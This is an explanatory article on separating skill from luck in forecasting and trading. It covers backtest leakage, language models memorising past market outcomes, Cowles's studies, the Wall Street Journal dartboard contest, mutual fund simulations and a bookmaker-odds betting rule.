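The paradox also weakens the Brier score's incentive for honest forecasts, because a contestant who cares only about coming first may do better by exaggerating. Aldous refers to research on scoring schemes that remove the incentive to exaggerate.

#### Does this happen in real tournaments?

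The result depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 15 points, to a range of 15 to 45, more accurate contestants were more likely to win, though the very best won less often than one might expect. Even the best geopolitical forecasters are probably well off the true probabilities, so the winner of a geopolitical forecasting contest is more likely to be one of the better forecasters.

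Aldous's model also assumes that contestants make independent errors. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a field of 300 contains far fewer than 300 independent chances of a lucky score. Shared errors make the effect smaller, but they can also favour the few forecasters who happen to disagree when most of the field is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from a series of tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Each year the organisers put the top performers into elite teams of "superforecasters". The superforecasters remained highly accurate on hundreds of new questions, two years in a row, when luck alone would have brought them back to the average. Aldous thinks the assumption that a good result is strong evidence of ability deserves scrutiny, but this hold-out test of the group is good evidence that many of its members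 were skilled. Their later accuracy may have come partly from working in elite teams, however, and the results do not establish that the organisers had found the most accurate forecasters in the field.

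## When does a test on past data overstate skill?

A strategy tested on past data can beat every random reference strategy because of a flaw in the data, without any forecasting ability. Suppose a program decides each morning whether to buy a share or bet against it, and a coding error lets it use that day's closing price. The program wins every day, and after a few weeks no random strategy is likely to match it. The tiny p-value correctly rules out chance, but the wins came from information that no trader could have had that morning.

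Correcting for the number of strategies tried doesn't reveal the error, because this record would still be statistically significant after any correction. A hold-out test on another part of the past data doesn't reveal it either, because the program gets the closing prices there too. Someone has to check that the information used for each trade was available at the time and that the trade was possible.

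### Information published later

Databases often label a figure by the period it describes rather than the day it was published. US consumer prices for a month come out around the middle of the next month. If a backtest of the consumer-price rule described earlier traded on the last day of the month, it would therefore use a number nobody had yet. Agencies also revise many economic statistics, and a database may keep only the latest version.

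Web pages also change after they are first published. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 forecasting questions with known answers and searched Google for pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong clue from after that date, and for 41%, a page gave the answer outright. One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but included launches up to 2023.

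An AI model then forecast 93 questions from 2025, after its training data ended. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. With pages containing strong clues or answers, its score was 0.108. The effect would be smaller on a typical set of questions, because the search had found a page with the answer for all 93 of these.

### Companies that failed

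Suppose 10 of 100 companies go bankrupt and the other 90 rise by 10%. Someone who held all 100 equally would lose 1%, but a database that lists only the survivors shows a gain of 10%. If the real strategy picks from the survivors and the random ones pick from the full list, the real one will look skilled.

Limiting both the tested strategy and the random strategies to surviving companies is fairer but doesn't fully solve the problem. A rule that buys shares after a steep fall does well in a database of survivors because the database leaves out companies that kept falling until they failed. Random strategies don't seek out shares that have fallen steeply, so they benefit less from the omission.

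Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, cite estimates that survivorship bias distorts annual returns by 0.1% to 0.9%. They also criticise tests of AI traders on a few shares, such as Tesla and Amazon, that became popular because they had done well.

### Prices nobody could trade at

On China's main stock exchanges, most shares can rise or fall by at most 10% a day. Once a share has risen by the limit, many people want to buy it and few want to sell, so a new buy order may go unfilled. A backtest that assumes such orders are filled includes purchases that a real trader might not have been able to make. This error inflates the results of a strategy that buys rising shares far more than those of random strategies, which seldom pick shares that have hit the limit.

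Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, built a simulator that avoids this. It doesn't let traders buy shares that have risen by the limit or sell shares that have fallen by it, and it fills orders at the next day's opening price. It also charges 0.05% to buy and 0.15% to sell.

### A small cost per trade

Suppose a strategy makes 1,000 independent trades with an average gain of 0.15% before costs and a standard deviation of 2%. The standard error of the average is 2% / √1,000 = 0.063%, so

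t = 0.15 / 0.063 = 2.37,

and the p-value is about 0.9%. A cost of 0.05% per trade lowers the average gain to 0.10%, which reduces t to 1.58 and raises the p-value to 5.7%. At the simulator's total cost of 0.20%, the average trade loses 0.05%.

If the random strategies trade as often and pay the same costs, the costs cancel out and the p-value stays at about 0.9%. The strategy then predicts better than chance, but not well enough to make money.

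Traders' own orders also move prices against them, and this cost grows with order size. Noguer i Alonso points out that a real pattern may persist because it is too small or too costly for anyone to exploit. A test that ignores costs may therefore find a statistically significant pattern that nobody could have traded at a profit.

### AI models that remember the outcome

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are trained on huge collections of text. When researchers test a model on events from before its training cutoff, the date its training data end, the text may already include the results.

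In July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by roughly 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 model only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. Showing it the headline about the loan would therefore not test whether it can judge news.

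Gao and colleagues asked the model the same question about many companies and dates, allowing it to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They measured how much it seemed to remember by the total probability it gave to "up" and "down". Before the cutoff in December 2023, these answers alone predicted share returns. The model's reading of headlines also predicted returns, and more accurately where it seemed to remember more. In 2024 the memory measure fell almost to zero and the extra accuracy was no longer significant, although they note that short periods after a cutoff give tests little power.

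In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that models recalled exact economic and financial figures even when told to ignore what happened later. They argue that once a model has seen the outcome, a correct answer is equally consistent with skill and memory.

#### Before and after the cutoff

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tested five AI trading agents that all ran on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded shares in the Nasdaq-100 index during two half-years, one in 2021 and one in 2024. The market rose 13% to 14% in both. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the 2024 period than in the 2021 period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

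Memory would produce this result, but luck could too. When an annualized Sharpe ratio is measured over half a year, its standard deviation from luck alone is about 1.4. For the difference between two half-years, the standard deviation is about 2, so even a fall from 4 to 2 would be only one standard deviation. The five agents also shared a model and a market, so they aren't five independent tests.

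Li, Zeng and colleagues' direct test of memory is more convincing. GPT-4o and two other models answered 2,000 questions about prices and market events from January 2022 to June 2023, and average scores ranged from 85% to 93% across the four types of question. In another test, they altered the news, prices or indicators the agents received, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that a fall in accuracy after a model's cutoff does not prove a leak. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of them still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to crowd forecasts. A model's knowledge goes out of date after its cutoff, and the resulting fall in accuracy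 looks like a leak.

Zhang and Stadie instead look for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops there. They found a drop of 0.078 Brier points for GPT-5.5 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), based on only 60 questions before the cutoff and 339 after it. They found no significant leak in several other models, but could not reliably detect leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

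Even a partial memory of the outcome can improve a score considerably. If it moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, the error falls to (1 − w) times its original size, and the Brier score to (1 − w)² times. Suppose the forecast would be 40% without the memory and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. Moving the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, halves the error and cuts the score by three-quarters, to 0.09.

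#### Hiding names and dates

Zhu and colleagues replaced company names with codes and dates with day numbers. To check the disguise, they asked ten AI models to identify 200 combinations of share and date. The best model named the right company in one of five guesses 10.2% of the time, and no model got both the company and the approximate date right more than 1.5% of the time.

When one trading agent could see real company names, it justified purchases by calling a company a "liquor leader" or recalling a particular day's price jump, neither of which was in the data it received. With the names hidden, it cited only recent returns and volatility, but its results hardly changed. When it could look up market data, its median return was −2.1% with names and dates visible and −1.8% with them hidden, so the information it recalled did not help it make money.

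In the main test, ten models traded shares in large Chinese companies from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. Five beat the index, which gained 36.9%, and the best gained 85.3%. Zhu and colleagues then subtracted the part of each portfolio's return that came from the general market and from broad preferences, such as favouring volatile shares. Only Claude Opus 4.7 made a positive return from choosing individual shares, at 0.2%, and the other nine ranged from −0.7% to −77.8%. The broad preferences might also reflect skill, but 27 months is a short time for judging that.

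Hiding dates does not always change the result. *MemTrial* (2026) compares portfolios chosen by AI models with an equal split across the available assets. With dates hidden, GPT-4.1 mini's portfolios beat the equal split by 0.13 percentage points per month before the cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 points after, adjusted for risk. With dates visible, they led by 0.08 points before the cutoff and trailed by 0.08 after. Either the model recognised the period from other clues or the drop had another cause.

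A good result on shares with their names hidden may still be luck. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, report a Sharpe ratio of 1.40 ± 0.22 for a system that traded anonymised shares during the first seven months of 2025. The ±0.22 reflects only how much the results varied across 20 runs of the system in the same market. For seven months, t is 1.40 × √(7/12) = 1.07 and the p-value is about 14%. When Jeon and Lee added 2024 to the test, the system's advantage was smaller in steadily rising markets.

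A more thorough solution is to train models only on text from before the test period. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares such models with versions also trained on later text, using each to pick shares from the news. In the two strongest models, later text raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 and from 3.37 to 3.52, so memory accounted for only a small part of the result. A weaker model improved from 0.86 to 1.46, and a fourth did not improve.

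#### More shares and more years

Li, Kim and colleagues re-examined two AI traders, FinMem and FinAgent, with a testing system called FINSABER. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023, while the share price fell 20%. In repeat tests, FinMem gained 5% with GPT-4o and 20% with the smaller version of GPT-4o.

The longer test ran from 2004 to 2024. In one version, FINSABER repeatedly drew five companies at random from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time, including companies that later left the stock market. Across 91 companies, holding the shares earned 6.7% a year on average, while FinAgent earned 4.5% and FinMem lost 0.1%. Both differences from holding were significant.

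Holding is hard to beat in a rising market, so Li, Kim and colleagues also ran two other versions of the test that adjusted for market exposure. Neither agent had a significant advantage in either version. FinAgent earned 14% a year on shares that had recently risen strongly, against 9.9% for holding them, but its average Sharpe ratio was lower, at 0.10 against 0.38. Much of the period probably lay within the models' training data, but that should have helped the agents, so it cannot explain their poor results.

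### Testing forward in time

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects AI models' forecasts of US economic statistics before their release, so the models cannot have seen the results. This is safer than testing a model on past events from after its stated cutoff because, as *OracleProto* (2026) warns, the model may have seen later data anyway.

But a forward test starts with no data. After six months, a trader's measured annual Sharpe ratio has to reach about 2.3 to be significant at the 5% level, and the trader needs a true ratio of about 3.5 to have an 80% chance of passing. The 26-day Kalshi pilot had no memory problem but was far too short to tell skill from luck. AI companies also replace their models often, and each new model needs a new test.

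A forward test can still mislead if the tester makes choices after seeing the results. A sound one records these in advance:

- The exact version of the model or trading program, its instructions and the information it may use.
- Which bets are eligible and how the stakes depend on the forecasts.
- The number of bets or the end date, or else a method that allows stopping at any time.
- The measure of success, the baseline and the grouping of linked bets.
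- How orders fill, what they cost, and what happens to failed orders, missing forecasts and cancelled markets.

The tester should also record each forecast with a time stamp and the price available at that moment, and store the record where the tester cannot change or delete it. The tester should register every attempt and publish the failures, because someone who runs 100 forward tests privately can still show only the best one.

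### Copying profitable Polymarket accounts

From October 13 to 24, 2026, Jia and Sun ran a forward test of copying successful Polymarket accounts, using selection rules they had set beforehand. Among other requirements, an account needed at least 20 resolved events in the previous 180 days and a win rate of at least 65%. Each copy had to follow within 300 seconds of the original trade and could cost at most five cents more per contract.

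Most copies were simulated purchases at the prices and quantities on offer at the time. Of 713 simulated orders, only 283 filled. In 201 of those, the copier paid more than the original trader, and the average difference across all 283 was one cent. The unfilled orders may have been the better ones, since prices are likely to move fastest after a well-informed trade.

The simulated account's profit depended on a single trade. The account made $76 in total on its 44 larger purchases and lost $32 on the 239 smaller ones.

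Jia and Sun also made 20 real purchases of about $1 each and lost $3.04. Thirteen cost more than the original trade, and the median delay was 112 seconds. In one basketball market the original trader paid 44 cents. The copy cost 45 cents plus a fee, or about 46.2 cents in all. The copier therefore had to win about 46.2% of such bets to break even, while the original trader had to win 44% before fees.

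The simulation matched real trading well for these small orders. Eighteen trades that both accounts made and closed lost $3.23 in the simulation and $3.19 in real trading. Larger orders would have used up the best prices and probably done worse.

Twenty bets are too few to show that copying loses money. At even odds, the total from 20 one-dollar bets has a standard deviation of about $4.50 from luck alone, which is more than the whole loss.

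## What has comparison with random picks shown about market professionals?

Economists have compared market professionals with random choices since the 1930s. They have mostly found that professionals as a group do no better than chance after costs, but they still disagree about whether a skilled minority exists.

### Cowles's playing cards

Alfred Cowles ran an investment service in Colorado Springs. According to Kapuria-Foreman, in *The Cowles Commission*, Cowles was disappointed by how badly forecasters had done, so after the crash of 1929 he stopped selling forecasts and began testing the records of rival services.

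*Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (Cowles, 1933) examined 24 financial publications that predicted the direction of the stock market between January 1928 and June 1932. For comparison, Cowles used playing cards to create 24 imaginary records that changed position at random times. ETF Trends (2013) notes that scientists at Los Alamos made such simulations famous as the Monte Carlo method more than a decade later.

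As a group, the publications did 4% a year worse than the average random record. The Irrelevant Investor, an investment blog, quotes Cowles's finding that the best forecasters gained no more than the best of the 24 random records, while the worst lost more than the worst random record.

Comparing the best forecaster with the best random record is a sound way to allow for selection, but one set of 24 random records is not enough for a test. Even if no forecaster had any skill, the best one would beat the best random record half the time. To get a p-value of 5% from this comparison, Cowles would have needed at least 19 sets, or 456 records worked out by hand.

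In a falling market, a habit of optimism is enough to make forecasters do worse than random records, so the 4% shortfall doesn't show that the forecasters' information was worse than useless. In 1931, when the market fell by 54%, they made 16 bullish forecasts for every three bearish ones. The publications shared this optimism, so their 24 results are far from independent.

Cowles also tested the selection of individual shares, and Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle* quotes the results. Sixteen financial services made about 7,500 recommendations, which did 1.43% a year worse than the average share. The shares that 20 fire insurance companies bought did 1.20% a year worse.

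### The longer study

*Stock Market Forecasting* (Cowles, 1944) followed 11 of the forecasters for longer, seven of them until July 1943. This time the reference was an investor who always kept half their money in shares, which represents the average of all possible forecasts. Two readers graded how bullish each forecast was. If the market rose by 10% in a week, a fully bullish forecaster gained 10%, a fully bearish one gained nothing and the reference gained 5%.

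The 11 forecasters beat the reference by an average of 0.2% a year. The best was ahead by 6.02% a year and the worst was behind by 5.62%. Cowles pointed out that the best of 11 attempts could look quite successful by chance.

This half-invested reference did not match the forecasters' optimism either. Of their 6,904 forecasts, 4,712 were bullish and 1,085 bearish, yet share prices fell by about a third over the period. Someone who was bullish every week would have finished at least 1.3% a year behind the reference. Shuffling each forecaster's own calls, as described earlier, would have separated their timing from their general optimism and might have made their timing look slightly better.

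### A record that chance may not explain

Cowles then traced the record of the most successful of the 11 forecasters back to 1903. Following its advice for 40 years would have returned 14.2% a year, including dividends and interest and after brokerage charges. Holding the shares in the Dow Jones industrial average, an index of large US companies, would have returned 10.9%. Cowles thought this success was probably not entirely accidental, though capital-gains tax might have taken most of the advantage.

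Cowles chose this forecaster for its results after 1927, so the earlier years can serve as a hold-out test. The test is imperfect because a forecaster with a poor early record would have been less likely to stay in business for 40 years. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. If the yearly difference from the Dow had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an average advantage of 3.3 points a year over 40 years would give a t-statistic of only about 1.7.

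The forecaster tried to follow trends, and Cowles had evidence that trends existed. In monthly share prices from 1836 to 1935, prices moved in the same direction as the month before 748 times and reversed direction 450 times. Coin tosses would have given about 599 of each, with a standard deviation of 17.3, so the counts were more than eight standard deviations from those expected by chance.

But Dimand and Veloce (2010), in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, point out that the result came partly from averaging, as Cowles himself showed in 1960. If prices move at random but each month's figure is the average of its daily prices, a rise late in one month also raises the next month's average. Consecutive changes in these averages then have a correlation of about 0.25 and go in the same direction about 58% of the time. The correct baseline is therefore about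 58% rather than 50%, which makes Cowles's figure of 62% much less surprising.

### Hamilton and the Dow Theory

Cowles's 1933 study also covered William Peter Hamilton, an editor of *The Wall Street Journal* whose editorials used the Dow Theory, a method of forecasting the market from trends in share prices. According to Novel Investor, Cowles counted 90 predictions of a change in the market, 45 right and 45 wrong. Following Hamilton from 1904 to 1929 would have earned 12% a year, against 15.5% for the Dow.

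Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998), in *The Dow Theory*, reached the opposite conclusion to Cowles, finding that Hamilton's calls gave high Sharpe ratios and positive alphas. The conclusions differ because Cowles compared returns without adjusting for risk. An investor who followed Hamilton was not always fully invested, and so took less risk than one who held the Dow throughout.

A lower return than the market's can be evidence of skill if the investor had less exposure to the market. Suppose safe investments paid 5% a year. An investor with half their money in the Dow, which returned 15.5%, and half in safe investments would have earned about 10.25%. If following Hamilton involved the same exposure to the market, a return of 12% would be an alpha of 1.75 percentage points. If the average exposure was more than two-thirds, the alpha would be negative.

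The count of correct calls also changed. LeCompte reports in *Classic Research* that Brown and colleagues examined 255 editorials and found Hamilton right about the market's short-term direction about 60% of the time. If these calls were independent, the p-value against a 50% baseline would be about 0.1%. But some editorials may have repeated earlier calls, and the right baseline depends on how often the market rose and how often Hamilton was bullish.

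Hamilton was also famous, and people may have remembered his editorials because his calls had been good. Later data avoid this problem. Brown and colleagues trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to imitate Hamilton's calls. According to a MarketWatch article quoted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Stephen Brown's research on the Dow Theory is featured*, the program beat buying and holding by 4.4 percentage points a year from 1930 to 1997. LeCompte's more cautious summary is that the theory had some predictive power after 1929, but trading costs ruled out large excess returns, especially from the 1970s. Hamilton's calls probably contained information, but it is less clear that following them would have earned an investor more than holding shares.

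### The dartboard contest

In 1988 *The Wall Street Journal* began a contest between professional investors' share picks and random ones. In each round, four professionals picked one share each, and the newspaper's staff picked four by throwing darts at the stock tables. From 1990 each round lasted six months, and a new one began every month.

*Journal's Dartboard Retires After 14 Years of Stock Picks* (Wall Street Journal, 2002) gives the results of 142 six-month contests between stocks picked by professionals and stocks picked by throwing darts. The professionals' picks gained 10.2% on average, compared with 3.5% for the darts and 5.6% for the Dow. The professionals beat the darts in 87 contests and the Dow in 76.

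If professionals were no better than darts, they would be expected to win about 71 of 142 contests, with a standard deviation of √(142 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.96. They won 87, which has a p-value of about 0.5% and is strong evidence of a difference. They beat the Dow 76 times, and a binomial test with the same 50% baseline gives a p-value of about 23%, so that result could easily be luck.

#### Why beating the darts is not proof of skill

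The economist Burton Malkiel, whose book inspired the contest, objected that professionals picked riskier shares, which rise faster when the market is rising. This can explain only part of the professionals' 6.7-percentage-point lead over the darts. If their shares were 20% more sensitive to the market than the shares chosen by darts, a 5.6% rise in the market would add about 1.1 percentage points to their gain.

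The contest also favoured the professionals by ignoring dividends. *The Wall Street Journal Investment Dartboard* (Allen and Awang-Damit, 1998) cites a study by Barber and Loeffler, which found that the professionals' picks paid substantially lower dividends than the darts' picks. A difference of two percentage points a year would be worth one percentage point per contest.

Malkiel also objected that publishing the professionals' picks raised their prices. The contest measured gains from the previous day's closing price, so any jump on publication counted towards the professionals' score. Allen and Awang-Damit found that in 1990 and 1991, picks by returning winners rose 3.28% more than expected on the day of publication, and picks by new contestants rose 2.60% more. These gains had almost disappeared 20 trading days later, so the jump explains little of the professionals' lead over six months.

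Risk and dividends might account for about two points of the professionals' average 6.7-point lead over the darts. Whether the other 4.6 points are more than luck depends on how much the results vary. In the last contest before the tally, the professionals gained 38% while the darts lost 17.8%. If the gap has a standard deviation of 30 points across contests, its average over 142 independent contests has a standard error of 2.5 points, which puts 4.6 points 1.8 standard errors above zero.

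The contests were not independent, however, because each overlapped with the five before it and the five after it. Let c be the correlation between the results of two contests held over exactly the same months. Contests that start one month apart share five of their six months, so their correlation is about 5/6 of c, and so on. The design effect is then

1 + 2c × (5/6 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 2/6 + 1/6) = 1 + 5c.

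If c is 0.2, the 142 contests count as 71 independent contests, and the p-value for beating the darts rises from 0.5% to about 3%. If c is 1, they count as 24, and the p-value is about 14%. Different contests involved different shares, so c was probably low, but the professionals' shared preference for fast-growing companies would have raised it.

#### Studies that disagree

Researchers who analysed the contest reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

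| Study | Professionals against darts | Professionals against the market |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Ahead after one week, behind after six months | Behind after six months |
| Atkins and Sundali | Ahead by a wide margin | Ahead of five indices, but not significantly |
| Dickens and Shelor | Ahead on price gains, no difference with dividends | No clear advantage over any index |

Liang, Ramchander and Sharma (1995), in *The Performance of Stocks*, compared 120 professional picks with 120 dart picks from October 1988 to June 1991. The professionals' picks rose 2.87% more than expected on publication. After six months they were 9.22% below expectations, while the dart picks had performed almost exactly as expected.

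The method may exaggerate this loss. Liang and colleagues based the expected return partly on how much each share had outperformed the market during an earlier year. If professionals chose shares that had recently done well, Liang and colleagues were in effect assuming that those shares would keep doing well. An earlier advantage of 0.07% a day would add almost 9% to the expected return over six months, so a share that matched the market would appear to have done very badly.

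Atkins and Sundali (1997), in *Portfolio managers versus the darts*, support the newspaper's own tally. Dickens and Shelor (2003), in *Pros win! Pros win!… or do they?*, also found that the professionals had larger price gains, even after adjusting for market risk. They then used stochastic dominance, which compares the whole range of results to test whether investors with a given attitude to risk would all prefer one set to the other. With dividends included, they found no difference between professionals and darts. The average returns may still have differed, since a higher average can come with a greater risk of large losses.

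### Why random picks can beat or trail an index

The darts gained 2.1 points less on average than the Dow, but this may have been luck. If the gap between four random shares and the Dow has a standard deviation of 20 points from one contest to the next, the average gap over 142 contests has a standard error of at least 1.7 points.

Random portfolios can also differ systematically from an index because most share indices give more weight to larger companies, while a random pick is as likely to be a small company as a large one. Suppose a market has one large company that makes up 90% of its value and nine equally small ones that share the other 10%. If the large company returns 8% and the small ones return 10%, the index returns 8.2%, but the average random pick returns 9.8%. If large companies do better than small ones, random picks return less than the index on average.

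Most random portfolios can trail the index even when their average return matches it. Suppose one of ten equally weighted shares doubles and the other nine do not move. The index gains 10%. A random portfolio of four shares has a 40% chance of including the share that doubled. It gains 25% if it does and nothing otherwise. Its average gain is also 10%, but it trails the index 60% of the time. In real markets, too, a few shares often make very large gains, and a small portfolio will usually miss them.

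If a random four-share portfolio beat the Dow only 45% of the time, the p-value for the professionals' 76 wins against the Dow would be about 2.5% instead of 23%. The dart portfolios are a better comparison than the Dow because they held four shares, as the professionals' portfolios did.

### Mutual funds in a world without skill

Mutual funds, which pool the money of many investors, offer far more data than the dartboard contest. In *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005) estimated how many excellent records luck alone would produce by simulating funds with the same exposures and risks as the real ones but no skill.

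They started by splitting each fund's monthly return above the safe rate into three parts:

return = α + (exposures × benchmark returns) + residual.

The four benchmark returns are those of the whole market and of three common strategies, which favour small companies, shares that are cheap relative to book value and shares that have recently risen. Alpha (α) is the average return that these exposures do not explain. The residual is what is left over in each month, and it averages zero. The simulation then works as follows:

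1. Estimate alpha, the exposures and the monthly residuals for each fund.
2. Draw months at random from the fund's residuals, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the real record.
3. Add these residuals to the part of the return that the exposures explain, leaving out alpha. The fund now has an artificial history with no skill.
4. Estimate alpha again from the artificial history. It will rarely be exactly zero, because the draw may include more good months than bad ones.
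5. Do this for every fund and rank the results. Repeat 1,000 times to see how good the best funds, or the top 10%, look through luck alone.

Kosowski and colleagues applied this to 1,788 US share funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002. Luck alone would have given nine of them an estimated alpha above 10% a year after costs, but 29 had one. Among funds with an estimated alpha above 7%, about half appeared skilled and half lucky. Evidence of skill was strongest for funds that invested in growing companies, and weaker after 1990.

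#### A different result from similar data

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, used a similar method and found much less skill. They ran 10,000 simulations using the returns of US share funds from 1984 to 2006. Each simulation drew the same months for every fund, which preserves the links between funds that hold similar shares. They concluded that few funds had enough skill to cover their costs. The average fund's alpha after costs was about −0.9% a year.

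Active investors as a group must trail the market after costs, which can be shown without simulation. All investors together own the whole market, so if index funds earn the market return before costs, everyone else must also earn it on average. One active investor can therefore beat the market before costs only if others fall short of it, and costs then bring the group's average below the market return.

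When Fama and French added back the funds' published expenses, they found evidence of both good and bad managers. The funds' true alphas were consistent with a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. On that estimate, about 16% of funds had a true alpha above 1.25% a year before expenses, and 2.3% had one above 2.5%.

These figures allow for more funds that cover their costs than the main result suggests. If every fund charged 1% a year, about a fifth would still have a positive true alpha after expenses. The simulation can miss such funds because it compares the real funds with simulated funds that all have just enough skill to cover their costs. Many real funds have less, so luck produces fewer top records than in the simulation, and this can offset the extra good records of skilled funds. Fama and French acknowledge that the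 many weaker managers may hide the skilled ones.

#### Why the two simulations disagree

Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on artificial data in which they knew which funds had skill. When no fund had skill, Kosowski and colleagues' method produced too many false positives. At the 5% level, the rate was 8.5% when the test used the best fund and 23.2% when it used the fund at the 90th percentile. Harvey and Liu attribute this to the method drawing the residuals separately from the benchmark returns.

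Fama and French's method had the opposite problem and usually missed real skill. Harvey and Liu tested it on five years of artificial data in which 5% of the funds had a substantial edge, with an annual alpha equal to 0.75 times the volatility of the fund's residuals. It detected that skilled funds existed at most 15% of the time, even at a lenient 10% significance level.

The cause was funds with short records, which Fama and French included if they had at least eight months of returns. The simulation draws the same calendar months for all funds, so a fund that existed for only part of the period may end up with fewer months than it really had. In one example, a fund with 23 months of returns received anywhere from 11 to about 42. When a simulated record is very short, an unskilled fund can easily have a very large t-statistic. The simulation without skill then produces so many extreme t-statistics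 that the real ones look ordinary.

Harvey and Liu suggest keeping Fama and French's method but requiring a longer record, such as 60 months, or discarding implausible t-statistics. With these changes, the evidence for skill among real funds falls between the two original results. The choice of method also affects results for British funds. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (Blake, Caulfield and colleagues, 2016) applied both methods to them and found that the average manager did not outperform after fees.

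### How many funds are skilled?

The simulations test whether any skilled funds exist. Laurent Barras, Olivier Scaillet and Russ Wermers estimated how many there are with a method based on the false discovery rate. According to CXO Advisory's summary of their results, about 9.6% of 2,076 US funds had a positive true alpha before expenses from 1975 to 2006, but only 0.6%, or about 12 funds, had one after expenses.

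Among funds whose true alpha is zero, half should have a two-sided p-value above 50%, while skilled and unskilled funds should seldom have one that high. The method therefore doubles the number of funds with p-values above 50% to estimate how many have a true alpha of zero. If 400 of 1,000 funds have p-values that high, the estimate is about 800. At the 5% level, 2.5% of those 800, or 20 funds, would have significantly positive alphas by luck. If 50 funds have significantly positive alphas, about 30 of them are skilled.

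Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, question whether the method has enough power, mainly because small edges are hard to detect. Suppose a fund has a true alpha of 2% a year, residual volatility of 6% a year, and nine years of returns. Its t-statistic then averages 1, and it has about a 33% chance of a p-value above 50%. A hundred such funds would produce about 33 of these high p-values. The method would double that number and add about 65 to its estimate of how many funds have no alpha. The estimate of 0.6% may therefore be too low if many funds have small edges, though the same problem hides funds with slightly negative alphas.

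### Skill that investors do not receive

All these studies measure returns as a percentage of the money invested. This may be a poor measure of a manager's skill, because a successful fund attracts new money and good opportunities become harder to find as the fund grows. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* instead measures the dollars a fund extracts from the market. On this measure, the average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between funds persisted for as long as ten years.

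Suppose a manager with $50 million beats the benchmark by 3% a year before fees, or $1.5 million. The fund then grows to $1 billion, and the advantage falls to 0.5%, or $5 million. The manager now extracts more money from the market than before, but if the fund charges 1%, its investors earn 0.5% less than the benchmark. A comparison of returns after costs would show no skill, and that is the relevant result for someone deciding whether to invest.

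## What has it shown about sports bettors and prediction-market traders?

Sports bettors and prediction-market traders can make hundreds of bets in a few months, so their records can provide evidence of skill much faster than those of mutual funds.

### A rule for finding generous odds

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, tested a football betting strategy that requires no knowledge of the game. The average odds across many bookmakers are a good guide to the chance of each result, so the researchers bet when a single bookmaker offered much higher odds than the others. Bookmakers sometimes do this, for example to attract customers or to balance the bets they have already taken.

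They used decimal odds, which give the total payout per dollar staked, so a winning bet at 2.50 returns $2.50 including the stake. For each possible result, they averaged the odds of up to 32 bookmakers and converted the average into a probability:

consensus probability = 1 / average odds.

This probability is slightly too high, because the odds include the bookmakers' margin. In 479,440 games, home wins happened about 3.4 percentage points less often than the consensus implied, and away wins about 3.7 points less often. The rule subtracts five points, which leaves some room for profit, and bets when

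highest odds on offer > 1 / (consensus probability − 0.05).

Suppose the average odds on a home win are 2.00, so the consensus probability is 50%. The rule bets only if some bookmaker offers more than 1/0.45 = 2.22. The true chance of a home win is about 46.6%, so a bet at 2.22 has an expected return of about 3.6%.

### Ten years of simulated bets

Kaunitz and colleagues first applied the rule to the odds available at the start of games between 2005 and 2015. Of the 56,435 bets it selected, 44.4% won. At $50 a bet, the profit was $98,865, or 3.5% of the money staked.

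Their random reference strategy placed as many bets as the rule, also at the highest odds on offer. It picked games at random but bet on home wins, draws and away wins in the same proportions as the rule. Across 2,000 runs, it lost $93,563 on average, with a standard deviation of $17,778. The rule's profit was 10.8 standard deviations above that average.

The random bets were on less likely results than the rule's bets, with average odds of 3.10 compared with 2.30, so the two were not closely matched. If outsiders were worse value than favourites, as in many betting markets, the random strategy was too easy to beat. The longer odds also made its results more variable. The return on a fair bet at odds of ω has a standard deviation of √(ω − 1) stakes, or about 1.45 at odds of 3.10 and 1.14 at 2.30.

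Comparing the rule's profit with zero avoids these problems. At odds of 2.30, luck alone gives the total from 56,435 bets of $50 a standard deviation of about $13,500, so the profit was about seven standard deviations above zero. Kaunitz and colleagues chose the five-point subtraction after trying values from one to ten points on past games, but choosing from so few values cannot explain a result this strong.

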